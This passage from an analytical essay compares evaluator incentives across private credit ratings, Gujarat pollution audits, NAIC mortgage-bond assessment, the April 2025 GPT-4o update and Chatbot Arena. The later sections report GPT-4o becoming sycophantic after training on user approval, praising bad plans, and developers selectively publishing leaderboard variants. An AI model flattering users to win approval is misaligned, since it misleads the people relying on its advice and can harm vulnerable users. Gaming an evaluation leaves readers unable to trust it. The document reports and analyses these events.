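It is hard to establish who pays for a private letter. Drexler and Polacek (2026), in *Market Knows Best*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, define private letters as ratings disclosed only to the investor who pays for them. Institutional Investor, describing the Columbia paper, reports that the agency shows the rating to the issuer and a limited set of investors, which suggests that the issuer is at least involved. KBRA's standard disclosure covers all its ratings together and lists payments from "issuers, insurers, guarantors and/or underwriters of debt securities". These "insurers" may well be firms that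 guarantee bonds, not life insurers that buy them.

Probably both arrangements exist. The difference matters less here than it did for S&P in 1974, because the borrower and the insurer both want a high grade. Where an investment firm arranges a loan and also owns the insurer that buys it, the borrower and the insurer may even belong to the same group. Private letters therefore show what happens when the investor has no wish to resist a generous grade, but they are not a clean test of the investor-pays model.

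### The regulators' own comparison

The Securities Valuation Office of the NAIC, the state insurance regulators' association, grades some securities itself. In 2024 NAIC analysts compared the office's grades for 109 securities with the private ratings those securities later received. The private ratings were about three notches higher on average. ThinkAdvisor's *Private Asset Graders Might Be Easy Graders* (2024) reported the analysts' warning that using such ratings without adjustment could leave insurers with too little capital.

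Rating agencies and insurers objected, and in May 2025 the NAIC withdrew the report "to undergo further editorial work". The NAIC had not published a new version by June 2026, according to The Royal Gazette.

The comparison probably overstates the gap for private ratings in general, because an insurer has most reason to buy a second opinion when the first was unusually harsh. If the office's errors are random, the 109 securities will include a disproportionate number that it graded too low, and an honest agency would grade them higher on average. The comparison also assumes the office's grades were right, and only later losses could show whether they were.

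### Losses at the same grade

Li, Oh and Ricciardi studied insurers' filings on more than $4 trillion of assets and found that privately rated bonds were about twice as likely to suffer a later credit loss as publicly rated bonds with the same grade. This put the private ratings two to three notches too high, so a private BBB carried about the same risk as a public BB+ or BB. Loss rates were still below 1 per cent, but the study covered fairly good years for borrowers.

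They also found that agencies downgraded the privately rated bonds less often. If higher risk alone explained the greater losses on these bonds, agencies should have downgraded them more often. An agency can expect investors or journalists to notice when a public rating is out of date, but the few people who see a private letter may prefer an outdated rating to a downgrade.

KBRA's reply makes seven objections. KBRA is one of the three agencies whose work is in question, but several of its points are good.

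One objection concerns the measure of loss. The Columbia paper counts other-than-temporary impairments, which are write-downs an insurer makes when it no longer expects to recover what it paid. Cox and colleagues point out that a bond can be written down without defaulting, or downgraded without a write-down, and that the paper counts a one-dollar write-down the same as one of several million. The count is therefore a limited guide to how much money was lost. The objection does less to explain the gap between private and public ratings, because insurers would have to write down privately rated bonds more readily than publicly rated bonds of equal quality, and it's hard to see why they would. Privately rated bonds rarely trade, so there is often no market price to force a write-down, and an insurer could more easily put one off.

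KBRA's objection to the paper's capital estimate is stronger. Li, Oh and Ricciardi calculate that insurers would need about $4.5 billion more capital if private ratings matched the bonds' performance. KBRA, which puts the figure at about $4 billion, notes that the calculation lowers every private rating by two notches. But the paper's clearest results come from junk bonds, which are only about a tenth of the privately rated total, so applying those results to the rest could easily make the estimate too high.

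KBRA adds that $4 billion is about half of one per cent of the industry's capital. It would reduce the industry's average capital ratio from 868 to 830 per cent of the regulatory benchmark. These figures are reasonable evidence that private ratings are not about to cause the life insurance industry to collapse. But they don't measure whether the grades are accurate, and an industry average is a poor guide to the position of an insurer with private letter ratings on a quarter of its bonds.

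The data also don't identify which agency rated each bond, so a strict agency could share the blame for a lenient one's ratings. Morningstar makes the same complaint. KBRA and Morningstar both say they apply the same standards to public and private ratings. The best evidence for this would be their own records of private ratings and later defaults. KBRA also objects to the paper's use of analysts' education and years of service as signs of an agency's ability. KBRA is right that these are weak evidence, and it notes that the older agencies had plenty of experienced analysts before 2008.

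### Separating default from illiquidity

Investors demand a higher yield on privately rated bonds than on publicly rated bonds with the same grade. Drexler and Polacek put the difference at 126 basis points for bonds that life insurers bought between 2020 and 2025. That is roughly the gap between A- and BBB-, but it does not by itself show that private ratings are three notches too high.

But a yield also compensates the buyer for illiquidity, the difficulty of selling a bond quickly at a fair price. A rating is not meant to measure illiquidity, so leaving it out does not inflate the grade. Drexler and Polacek therefore estimated default risk and illiquidity separately.

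To measure default, they tracked the bonds that insurers bought from 2020 to 2024 and counted those that had fallen to the NAIC's lowest category, equivalent to CC or below, by the end of 2025.

| Bonds | Defaults, private rating | Defaults, public rating |
|---|---|---|
| Investment grade | 34 (0.88%) | 53 (0.17%) |
| Junk | 30 (1.32%) | 119 (1.65%) |

After controlling for each bond's grade and other features, the researchers found that bonds with private ratings were 0.5 of a percentage point more likely to default. They equate this with one notch of inflation, though the result is statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level. Among safer bonds, the difference was 1.3 points, which they equate with three notches. They found no difference among riskier bonds.

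These notch figures depend on the starting rating. In the S&P default records behind them, 0.19 per cent of A bonds default within three years, compared with 0.51 per cent of BBB bonds and 1.17 per cent of BBB- bonds. An extra half a percentage point of default risk takes a BBB bond most of the way to BBB-, one notch down, but it takes an A bond past BBB, more than three notches down. "One notch" is therefore a fair description near the bottom of investment grade, but the same extra risk is a much larger error higher up the scale.

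Drexler and Polacek measured illiquidity by how much a bond's yield rose, and its price fell, when insurers sold it. Selling everything that insurers held of a privately rated bond raised its yield about 47 basis points more than selling a similar publicly rated one. Most of that difference came from how strongly the price reacted to large sales. Around BBB, a one-notch difference in default risk adds about 57 basis points of yield, so the two together account for about 104 of the 126 basis points. The private letter may itself cause some of the illiquidity, since a buyer who can't see the grade, or doesn't trust it, will offer less.

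Drexler and Polacek found that knowing a bond had a private rating added almost nothing to predictions of default once they controlled for the yield at which the insurer bought it. The insurers had evidently demanded a higher yield for the extra risk rather than relying on the inflated grade to value the bond. Their regulators, however, used that grade to set the capital charge.

The Chicago and Columbia papers agree that private grades are too high on average, but they disagree about which bonds are most affected. The Columbia results are strongest for junk bonds, while Drexler and Polacek find the problem in safer ones. Defaults are rare in both groups, and 34 is a small sample. The two papers also use different measures. A bond's NAIC category usually follows its rating, so if agencies are slow to downgrade private letters, as the Columbia paper finds, Drexler and Polacek may be missing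 some defaults among privately rated bonds. For now, it would be unwise to rely on either paper to identify the most inflated grades, or to accept KBRA's suggestion that the problem is confined to junk bonds.

### The same company in the same quarter

Privately rated bonds often come from different kinds of borrowers than publicly rated bonds, and controls cannot capture every difference. Gschossmann and colleagues therefore compare bonds that the same company issued in the same quarter. The privately rated bonds had capital charges about 1.9 percentage points lower. A bond's charge also fell when it switched from a public to a private rating.

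A company's bonds can still differ in their terms. Privately rated bonds are more often secured on particular assets, which would justify a better grade. After controlling for these terms, the economists still find that private ratings go with yields about 95 basis points higher at the same grade. The 1.9-point gap can't come mainly from the top of the scale, where the full range from AAA to A- spans only 0.86 of a point. Much of it must come from lower-rated bonds, and in that respect it fits the Columbia results better than the Chicago ones.

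None of these studies can be used to separate shopping by insurers from catering by agencies. If an insurer keeps a private letter only when its rating is higher than the public one, the letters in its filings will be too high even if every agency is honest. The IMF's figures show that the specialised agencies have won most of the new business, but they don't show how.

### Which insurers bought them

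If confidentiality were the only reason for private ratings, the 2021 reform should not have affected who used them. How much the reform raised an insurer's capital requirements depended on which bonds it already held. An insurer with a lot of A- bonds, for instance, faced a much larger increase than one with AAA bonds.

The Columbia, Chicago and *Giving Life* papers all find that the insurers hit hardest by the reform turned more to private ratings. Gschossmann and colleagues estimate that a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure to the reform raised the share of an insurer's bonds with private letter ratings by 0.77 of a percentage point, from an average of about 1.57 per cent beforehand. The effect was strongest among insurers with little capital to spare. It appeared in privately rated bonds, whether sold publicly or privately, but not in publicly rated bonds sold privately. So the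 insurers were not simply looking for illiquid investments that paid more.

Drexler and Polacek's estimates imply that, among large insurers in 2022, the hardest-hit tenth held about two percentage points more of their assets in privately rated bonds than the least affected tenth. Drexler and Polacek find that the effect began in 2018, soon after the NAIC disclosed the new charges, and had disappeared by 2025. Gschossmann and colleagues find that it began around 2021 and kept growing. These findings conflict on timing, but neither fits an explanation based on confidentiality alone.

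The reform explains only part of the boom. Gschossmann and colleagues attribute about $33 billion of demand to the reform by the end of 2024, or 8 per cent of the privately rated bonds that life insurers then held. They also calculate that about half of the apparent improvement in the safety of insurers' portfolios after the reform came from inflated private grades.

In the early 1970s, investor-paid grades were stricter than issuer-paid ones because S&P's subscribers wanted to know which bonds were safe. But a life insurer with a private letter has usually formed its own view of the bond and needs the grade for its regulator. Changing who pays does little to prevent inflated grades if the new payer also gains from them. Secrecy makes the problem worse, because rival agencies and outside investors can't object to a grade they never see. Similarly, when a user consults a chatbot alone, nobody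 else reads the reply.

### The power to challenge a rating

Regulators can see more than the market can, because since 2022 insurers have had to give the NAIC a report of the agency's reasoning for each private rating. Since 2024, a bond without that report has received a grade equivalent to CCC and a capital charge of 23.8 per cent.

In August 2024 the NAIC also gave its valuation office the power, starting on 1 January 2026, to challenge individual ratings. Drexler and Polacek give that date as the start, while KBRA's *Private Credit* says implementation has been delayed. Mayer Brown's *US NAIC Fall 2025 National Meeting Highlights* (2026) largely explains the conflict. The office's director, Charles Therriault, told a meeting in December 2025 that the process was not yet operational, because the NAIC still needed changes to its computer systems and agreements on data security. The legal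 power therefore took effect on time, but the office could not yet use it. An NAIC briefing from March 2026, Sonnichsen, Oppenheim and Dunne's *How Insurance Regulators Ensure Insurers Have Enough Money to Pay Claims*, says the office has this power but not when it began, or would begin, to use it.

A challenge starts when a regulator or a member of the office's staff thinks a grade is unreasonable. If the office's credit committee agrees, insurers that hold the bond have 45 days to send information, and can get 45 more. The committee then grades the bond itself. It can ask for the rating's removal only if the two grades differ by at least three notches, and a group of state regulators makes the final decision.

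That threshold will catch the worst cases but miss ordinary inflation. If private ratings are one notch too high on average, most inflated ratings cannot be challenged, and the NAIC itself expects "very limited use" of the power. An insurer that loses a rating may also use another agency's rating if it has one, which gives it a reason to get more than one.

The NAIC has a broader plan to vet the agencies themselves. An agency now needs only SEC recognition for the NAIC to accept its ratings. Under a proposal published in May 2026, the NAIC would test whether each agency's grades match the NAIC's own categories, and could refuse all of an agency's ratings. Agencies already on the NAIC's list would stay on it provisionally for 36 months. At the NAIC's August meeting, critics asked for more protection for agencies and questioned whether the NAIC was intruding on the SEC's role (Baysinger, Campbell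 and colleagues, 2026, *NAIC Report*). The working group sent the proposal back for revision. In September the NAIC defended its supervision of insurers' private credit investments in a reply to Senator Elizabeth Warren, according to Claims Journal's *Insurance Regulators Defend State-Led Model in Reply to Warren* (2026).

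## Assigned evaluators: factory auditors in Gujarat and mortgage bonds held by US insurers

A life insurer that wants a private letter rating can choose the agency, as can a bank selling mortgage bonds. Senator Franken's plan would have taken that choice away from the banks, but the SEC never adopted it. Two other cases offer better evidence on assigned evaluators. Economists assigned auditors to factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, and the auditors' reports became far more accurate. US insurance regulators hired their own assessors for mortgage bonds, and insurers ended up holding riskier bonds with much less capital behind them.

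### Factories that chose their own auditors

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat began requiring yearly environmental audits of factories likely to pollute heavily. An auditor visited each factory for about a day in each of three seasons and measured the pollution in its waste water and chimney gases. The auditor then reported to the factory and the state regulator. The factory chose and paid the auditor, as a borrower chooses and pays its rating agency under issuer-pays.

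The court tried to keep auditors honest by barring firms from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row, a stricter limit than the four years that the EU later set for some credit ratings. The regulator could also decertify auditors who filed false reports. Even so, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that factories, auditors and the regulator all considered the audits unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit on average, but a full set of samples and laboratory tests at a textile mill would have cost about 40,000, so many auditors must have skipped some of the measurements.

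The economists and the regulator ran a two-year experiment with all 473 factories, most of them textile mills, that were subject to these audits in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions. They randomly selected 233 for new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones.

Under the new rules, each factory had to use an auditor the researchers had picked at random. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks. These repeat readings are called back-checks. The colleges were barred from auditing this class of factory, so they did not compete with the auditors for work.

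In the second year, the researchers also began to pay auditors for accuracy. For each pollutant, they subtracted the back-check reading from the auditor's reading and divided the result by the standard deviation of the back-checks. They averaged these gaps separately for water and air, and then combined them:

score = (average water gap + average air gap) / 2.

A score of zero means the auditor's readings matched the back-checks on average, and a negative score means they reported too little pollution. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average fee at 45,000. Readings that are too high cancel out ones that are too low, so an auditor could lose money for bias but not for careless errors in both directions.

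### Fewer false reports

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also back-checked a sample of the factories that still chose their own auditors. The legal limit for particulates, the soot and dust in chimney gases, was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors reported that 7 per cent of these factories exceeded it, but 59 per cent did in the back-checks.

Most of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. The back-checks did not show this pattern, as they would have if factories had cleaned up just enough to comply. Auditors seem to have made up figures that would pass without attracting attention. They even overstated the pollution from some very clean factories, perhaps because writing down an ordinary pass was cheaper than measuring and documenting a very low reading.

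| | Factory chose the auditor | Researchers assigned the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| All pollutants: readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |
| Particulates: auditors' readings at 75–100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Particulates: back-check readings at 75–100% of the limit | 19% | 14% |
| All pollutants: average gap between auditor and back-check, in standard deviations | −0.30 | about −0.09 |

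The new rules therefore removed about 80 per cent of the false passes and 70 per cent of the average understatement. The assigned auditors still reported far more particulate readings just below the limit than the back-checkers did, so some false reporting remained.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules in the same year, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. The share of readings they reported as within the limit was about 18 percentage points lower at factories they were assigned than at factories that hired them. The same firms reported differently under different incentives, so the improvement did not come from more honest firms volunteering for the experiment. Similarly, two teams at one rating agency had made different assumptions about the same CDOs.

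### Less pollution from the dirtiest factories

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at factories in both groups and found it was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average where they had assigned the auditors. Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, while the change in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance.

Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, an increase that could be due to chance. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to how the regulator punished violations. It threatened to close a factory or ordered its power cut off in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where pollution was less than one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70 per cent where it was over ten times the limit. Accurate reports therefore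 gave very dirty factories a strong reason to clean up, but gave factories slightly over the limit little reason to do so.

The estimate is sensitive to a few control factories with extremely high readings. Capping the top 1 per cent of readings cuts the average reduction to 0.11 standard deviations. The researchers believe the high readings are genuine, because those factories had long records of violations. They tentatively estimate the reform's benefits at $7,300 per factory and its costs at $1,300, but warn that these figures rest on strong assumptions.

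### Which parts of the package mattered

Every factory in the treatment group got random assignment of auditors, central payment, the higher fee and the back-checks together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed to the effect. The sample of 473 factories was too small to test each one separately.

Pay for accuracy began a year after the other changes, which provides some evidence of its separate effect. During the first year, assigned auditors reported less pollution each season, probably because the factories were cleaning up. When accuracy pay began, their reported readings rose by about 0.26 standard deviations, while readings at the other factories hardly changed. This suggests that the bonus made auditors more truthful. However, the researchers also reassigned auditors at the start of the second year, and more firms took part, so the bonus may not explain the whole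 increase.

The bonus was not essential, though. Assigned auditors were already reporting more pollution than the others at the start of the first year, when all of them earned the same fee. They may have expected to lose future assignments if their work was inaccurate.

The evidence on back-checks is weaker. Near the end of the experiment, auditors whose work at a factory had recently been back-checked became more accurate at the factories that had hired them, where they had not previously expected checks. A recent back-check made no difference at assigned factories, where they had expected checks for nearly two years.

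The higher fee probably wouldn't have worked alone. Assigned auditors earned about 21,000 rupees more per audit than the going rate, but taking and testing all the samples cost about 26,000 rupees more than inventing the results. Without back-checks, an auditor could have kept the extra money and kept inventing results. Central payment without assignment would have let factories keep choosing lenient auditors, and back-checks without assignment would still have given auditors a reason to seek a reputation for leniency. It makes sense to treat the reforms as a package, though the experiment doesn't prove that every part was necessary.

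This partly answers Mandel's objection that an evaluator with guaranteed work has little reason to do it well. The assigned auditors did better work, but someone could check it within days, whereas a comparable check on a ten-year bond's rating isn't possible for years. Duflo and colleagues also note that auditors of company accounts need time to learn a client's books, so a regulator might have to assign them for longer periods. Over more years than the experiment covered, back-checkers might also start to collude with the auditors.

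### A loss estimate in place of a rating

In 2009, the NAIC stopped using credit ratings to set insurers' capital requirements for mortgage-backed securities without a government-backed guarantee. The NAIC explains that ratings had been too slow to reflect bad news. By late 2009, however, they reflected much of it. According to *Regulatory Forbearance in the U.S. Insurance Industry* (Becker, Opp and Saidi, 2020), S&P downgraded half of all structured securities that year, and insurers' capital requirement for mortgage securities would have quadrupled under the old rules.

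The NAIC invited bids to assess about 18,000 securities backed by home loans. Twenty firms applied, and the NAIC chose PIMCO, a bond investment manager. In 2010 it hired another investment manager, BlackRock, to assess securities backed by commercial property loans, and from 2016 BlackRock assessed both kinds. Neither the banks that created the securities nor any individual insurer that held them had a say in these choices.

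The modellers estimated how much of each bond's principal, the amount originally lent, borrowers would fail to repay in five scenarios for the economy and property prices. The central scenario had a probability of 50 per cent. On each side of it were a moderate scenario with a probability of 22.5 per cent and an extreme one with 2.5 per cent. Suppose a bond would lose 10 per cent of its principal in the central scenario, 20 per cent in the moderately bad one, 60 per cent in the worst and 4 per cent in each of the two good ones. Leaving out the discount for losses that come later, the expected loss is

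0.5 × 10 + 0.225 × 20 + 0.025 × 60 + 0.25 × 4 = 12 per cent.

The NAIC treated such a bond as worth 88 per cent of its face value. It then compared that figure with the bond's book value, the value in the insurer's own accounts. As a share of face value, the capital requirement was approximately

book value − (1 − expected loss).

If an insurer had written the bond down to 90, the difference was 2, or 2.2 per cent of the book value. The NAIC sorted these percentages into six categories, and 2.2 per cent fell into one with a charge of 1.3 per cent for life insurers, or $1.17 for each $90 of book value. If the insurer had written the bond down to 88 or less, it got the lowest charge, 0.4 per cent.

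After the crisis, accounting rules had made insurers write most of these securities down to their market price, which averaged 81 per cent of face value. The modellers' valuations averaged 86 per cent, so most of the bonds qualified for the lowest charge. Becker and Opp (2013), in *Regulatory Reform and Risk-Taking*, trace part of the gap to the modellers' calculation, which left out lost interest payments and discounted future losses without adjusting for their tendency to come in bad times.

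The NAIC wanted to avoid "double jeopardy", in which an insurer that has already lost capital by writing down a bond is penalised again with a higher charge on it. That is a fair argument about losses already recorded, but capital is supposed to cover unexpected losses. In the worst scenario, the bond in the example repays only $40, so an insurer holding it at $90 loses another $50 and has $1.17 set aside. A large insurer could cover an occasional loss like this with gains elsewhere if bonds failed independently, but a slump in property prices hits mortgage bonds together, which is also what ruined the CDOs.

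### Was the new measure more accurate?

Becker and Opp found that the modellers' estimates contained some information about future defaults that ratings and market prices lacked, but overall the estimates predicted defaults no better than the ratings did. The agencies had revised these ratings after the crash, replacing the inflated originals.

The capital categories became much worse at separating safe bonds from risky ones. More than 10 per cent of the home-loan securities in the safest new category defaulted within three years, compared with under 1 per cent of those that ratings would have put in the safest category. This comparison exaggerates the danger somewhat, because a default costs an insurer less if it has already written down the bond. The economists also identified defaults partly from later ratings, which probably made the agencies look better.

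### How insurers responded

All three studies of the change found that it saved insurers a great deal of capital. Becker and colleagues put the saving at over $18 billion by 2010. Ellul, in *Paper Spotlight*, gives the estimate from Hanley and Nikolova's *Rethinking the Use of Credit Ratings in Capital Regulations* (2021) as $17.6 billion. Becker and Opp calculate that in 2012 insurers needed $3.73 billion in capital for these securities, instead of $19.36 billion under the old rules. Calculations like this last one apply the old charges to the bonds insurers actually held, but under the old rules insurers would have sold some of those bonds and needed less capital.

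Insurers normally sell some bonds after a downgrade, because the lower grade means a higher capital charge. Becker and colleagues compared mortgage securities with other bonds before and after 2009 to see whether this changed. Insurers became less likely to sell downgraded mortgage securities, but not other downgraded bonds. For mortgage securities downgraded from investment grade to the top junk category, the chance of a sale in a given year fell by 2.2 percentage points, about a sixth of the average rate.

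The steps between the NAIC's categories provide a further test, because bonds just above and just below a step carry nearly the same risk but different capital charges. At one step, the charge for a life insurer jumped from 1.3 to 4.6 per cent. In most versions of the test, life insurers were about four percentage points more likely to sell a bond just above this step than one just below it. This is strong evidence that they were responding to the charge itself, and therefore that lower charges led them to keep risky bonds. Property and casualty insurers responded much less.

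The new rules also applied to newly issued bonds. According to Becker and Opp, 92.5 per cent of the new commercial mortgage securities that insurers bought in the two years before the change were investment grade, compared with 47 per cent in the two years after it. For new corporate bonds, which still had capital charges based on ratings, the share fell only from 91.3 to 89.1 per cent. Insurers also bought a larger share of all new junk-rated mortgage securities, so the shift in their purchases did not just reflect what banks were selling.

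Junk bonds made up 22 per cent of insurers' mortgage securities in 2009 and 34 per cent in 2015, while their share of insurers' other bonds stayed at about 5 per cent. Banks issued few new mortgage securities in those years, so most of the increase came from old bonds that insurers kept.

The reform had benefits too. Hanley and Nikolova found that insurers became less likely to sell distressed mortgage securities, to sell corporate bonds just to record a profit, or to raise money from outside investors. Mass selling in a crisis could have pushed prices down further and caused some insurers to fail. But Ellul notes that the insurers whose portfolios had done worst in the crisis were more likely to buy low-rated mortgage securities afterwards.

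### The regulator's own interests

PIMCO and BlackRock had conflicts of interest of their own. Both traded mortgage bonds and managed money for insurers, so they could have gained by favouring bonds they held or wanted to sell. The two studies that tested for this found no sign of it. The leniency came mainly from the formula in which the NAIC used the firms' estimates.

It is unclear why the NAIC chose that formula. The industry may have pressed for it. Insurers that gained from the 2010 change had average assets of $10 billion, compared with $1.7 billion for the rest, and large life insurers gained most. But large life insurers also owned more mortgage securities, so they would have gained most whatever the motive. The NAIC may instead have wanted to prevent insurers from failing, or to stop them from selling bonds that it thought were temporarily underpriced. Prices later recovered. These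 two motives explain emergency relief for old bonds, but not why the NAIC set no end date and included new bonds. The industry's influence explains those choices better, although the NAIC may simply have wanted one set of rules for all mortgage securities.

In Gujarat, the people who assigned the auditors had no stake in a factory passing. The NAIC, by contrast, was responsible for insurers that might have failed under a strict measure. It had also supervised insurers under the old system, when rating agencies decided how risky each bond was. Once the NAIC designed the measure itself, it could reduce the industry's capital requirement without any evaluator giving a dishonest answer.

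Back-checks and pay for accuracy would not have solved this problem, because the capital could have been too low even if PIMCO's and BlackRock's estimates were perfectly accurate. The modellers had already worked out what each bond would lose in the worst scenario, and the NAIC could have based its charges on that figure instead of the average.

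## User votes in practice: GPT-4o in April 2025 and Chatbot Arena

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. It trained the new version partly on users' approval, tested it on a small group of users, and released it because those users liked it. OpenAI had no check for flattery comparable to the one in Gujarat, where auditors whom the researchers assigned to factories knew that someone might repeat their readings within weeks.

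### How the update went out

OpenAI builds an update by testing many small training changes separately and then combining them. During reinforcement learning, it scores the model's answers on several criteria at once, such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the April update added a score based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The update also included changes to the chatbot's memory of a user's earlier conversations and to how recent its data was.

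OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It gives no weights, but an invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose an honest reply to a café plan scores 1.0 on the primary signal and 0.2 on thumbs, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If thumbs have a weight of w and the primary signal has the rest, training favours the flattering reply when

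0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w > 1.0(1 − w) + 0.2w,

which happens once w passes about 0.36. Below that weight the honest reply still wins, so a developer could add some thumbs data without seeing any harm and then add slightly too much.

Before the release, OpenAI got good results from its tests on fixed sets of questions and from its A/B tests, in which a company gives some users a new version and compares their clicks, choices and usage with everyone else's. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation. They report that engineers had by then narrowed many versions down to the handful that did best on tests of intelligence and safety. Users preferred the replies of a version staff called HH and were more likely to come back to it the next day. User approval therefore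 influenced the result both as a reward in training and when OpenAI chose between the finished versions.

According to OpenAI, some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on tests. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Either way, OpenAI's own experts had warned it, and it overruled them because the user numbers were good. It also had no sycophancy test that new versions had to pass, although it had published guidelines telling its models to avoid sycophancy and its competitor Anthropic had built such a test in 2022.

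The update reached all users on Friday 25 April. Complaints began almost immediately. One user mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

### How much the thumbs-up clicks explain

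OpenAI's account establishes that the update added a reward for thumbs-up clicks, that the users who tried it liked it, and that the resulting model was much more sycophantic. OpenAI is more tentative about the cause. Its "early assessment" is that several changes "may have played a part" in combination, and it says user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. It describes no experiment that trained the same model without that reward. Employees were more definite, telling the Times that teams went through the ingredients of HH and found they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

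The system prompt may have contributed too. Fortune (2025) quotes what appear to be the prompts from before and after the change, published by a poster known as Pliny. The earlier one included an instruction to "match the user's vibe", which was replaced in the later one by an instruction to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". A model instructed to match the user's mood could flatter someone excited about a bad plan, even without any change in training.

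April's new reward alone also doesn't easily explain the sycophancy of the version that OpenAI restored. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, which included this March version. It didn't have the new reward, but *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first and shorter account, says that the company also teaches its models with signals like thumbs-up clicks, apparently as a general practice. The March version may have learned to flatter from an earlier use of clicks, or from ordinary preference training with paid crowd-workers. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune that the problem is a side effect of how developers train all these models. Separating these causes would take controlled experiments.

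It is also unclear why users in the A/B test liked a model that the public ridiculed within days. OpenAI says it focused too much on short-term feedback and did not fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Users may enjoy a compliment at first but find it irritating by the twentieth time. It is also possible that the people who complained were not typical, and that most users went on liking HH. That would be more worrying, because OpenAI would then have measured approval accurately, and a larger or longer test would have given the same result.

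People who posted ChatGPT's absurd replies online probably helped expose the problem, since others could then see how it was responding to everyone. Most conversations stay private, like the rating letters that insurers buy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who were hospitalized and three who died. HH was in general use for only a few days, so it can't account for most of a pattern that lasted through the spring and summer. Case reports also can't establish how many of these people would have become ill anyway.

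### Complaints about a colder model

In May 2025 OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems, including sycophancy, as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests looked good and the evidence against a model was only qualitative. It also promised to test new versions for sycophancy, give its expert testers more say and sometimes let volunteers try a version early. These measures address the decision that went wrong in April, but they work only if OpenAI is willing to release a model that users like less.

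In August, OpenAI released GPT-5, which was less validating than GPT-4o and pushed back more against delusional ideas. Outside psychiatrists who compared the two models thought GPT-5 was safer. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT at the same time, and some users said that the new model was cold and that they felt they had lost a friend. After an outcry from paying customers, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*.

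In October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users and that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. A linked memo set a goal of 5 per cent more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI (2026) later said that feedback from people who preferred GPT-4o's warmth had "directly shaped" its next two models, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, with only 0.1 per cent of users still choosing it each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that the model's fans revolted again just beforehand. Outside developers could still build products on GPT-4o, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

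This resembles S&P's experience in 2011, when it lost commercial mortgage business and then became more lenient. The comparison is imperfect because a chatbot can be warm and still tell someone that the rent is too high. OpenAI now lets users choose a friendlier tone, and there is no evidence in these events that GPT-5.1 or GPT-5.2 gave less accurate advice than GPT-5. The events do show that a developer can lose goodwill by making a model less agreeable, and hear about it within a day.

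In its first account, OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, but a chatbot's developer can observe long-term use much more easily than long-term benefit. In 2024 OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for a month. On average, the people who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. This doesn't prove that heavy use caused these outcomes, because unhappy people may talk to a chatbot more, but it is a good reason not to treat a user's return as evidence that the advice was good.

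It is hard to tell from what companies publish how directly user signals enter training in 2026. In its January announcement, OpenAI doesn't specify whether users' feedback served as reward data for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 or only guided its designers. The difference matters because designers can ignore a request for more praise, whereas feedback used as reward data affects the model automatically.

### Ranking chatbots by vote

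User votes also help developers without a large audience of their own. In 2023, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started Chatbot Arena, a website now called Arena. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site then reveals the models' names. By June 2026, visitors had submitted more than 10 million comparisons, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google routinely cited the rankings when they launched models, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026).

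The roles in Chatbot Arena differ from those in the GPT-4o case. The chatbot is the assessed party, its developer is like a borrower seeking a rating, and the voters are the evaluators. The relying parties are the people and companies who choose a model by its rank.

Arena turns votes into scores with the same formula that reward models use, but on a different scale. A 100-point lead means winning about 64 per cent of votes, and a 17-point lead means winning about 52 per cent. Many models have similar scores, so a small change in score can move one past several others.

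### Private variants and published scores

Developers can enter unreleased models on Chatbot Arena under codenames. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined records of about 2 million votes and found that some developers had tested many private variants without having to publish all the scores. Meta tested 27 shortly before releasing Llama 4 in spring 2025, or 43 including those on Arena's separate leaderboard for images. Google had ten on the main site between January and March, and academic laboratories had none. The paper discloses that several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with these companies and had entered its own models.

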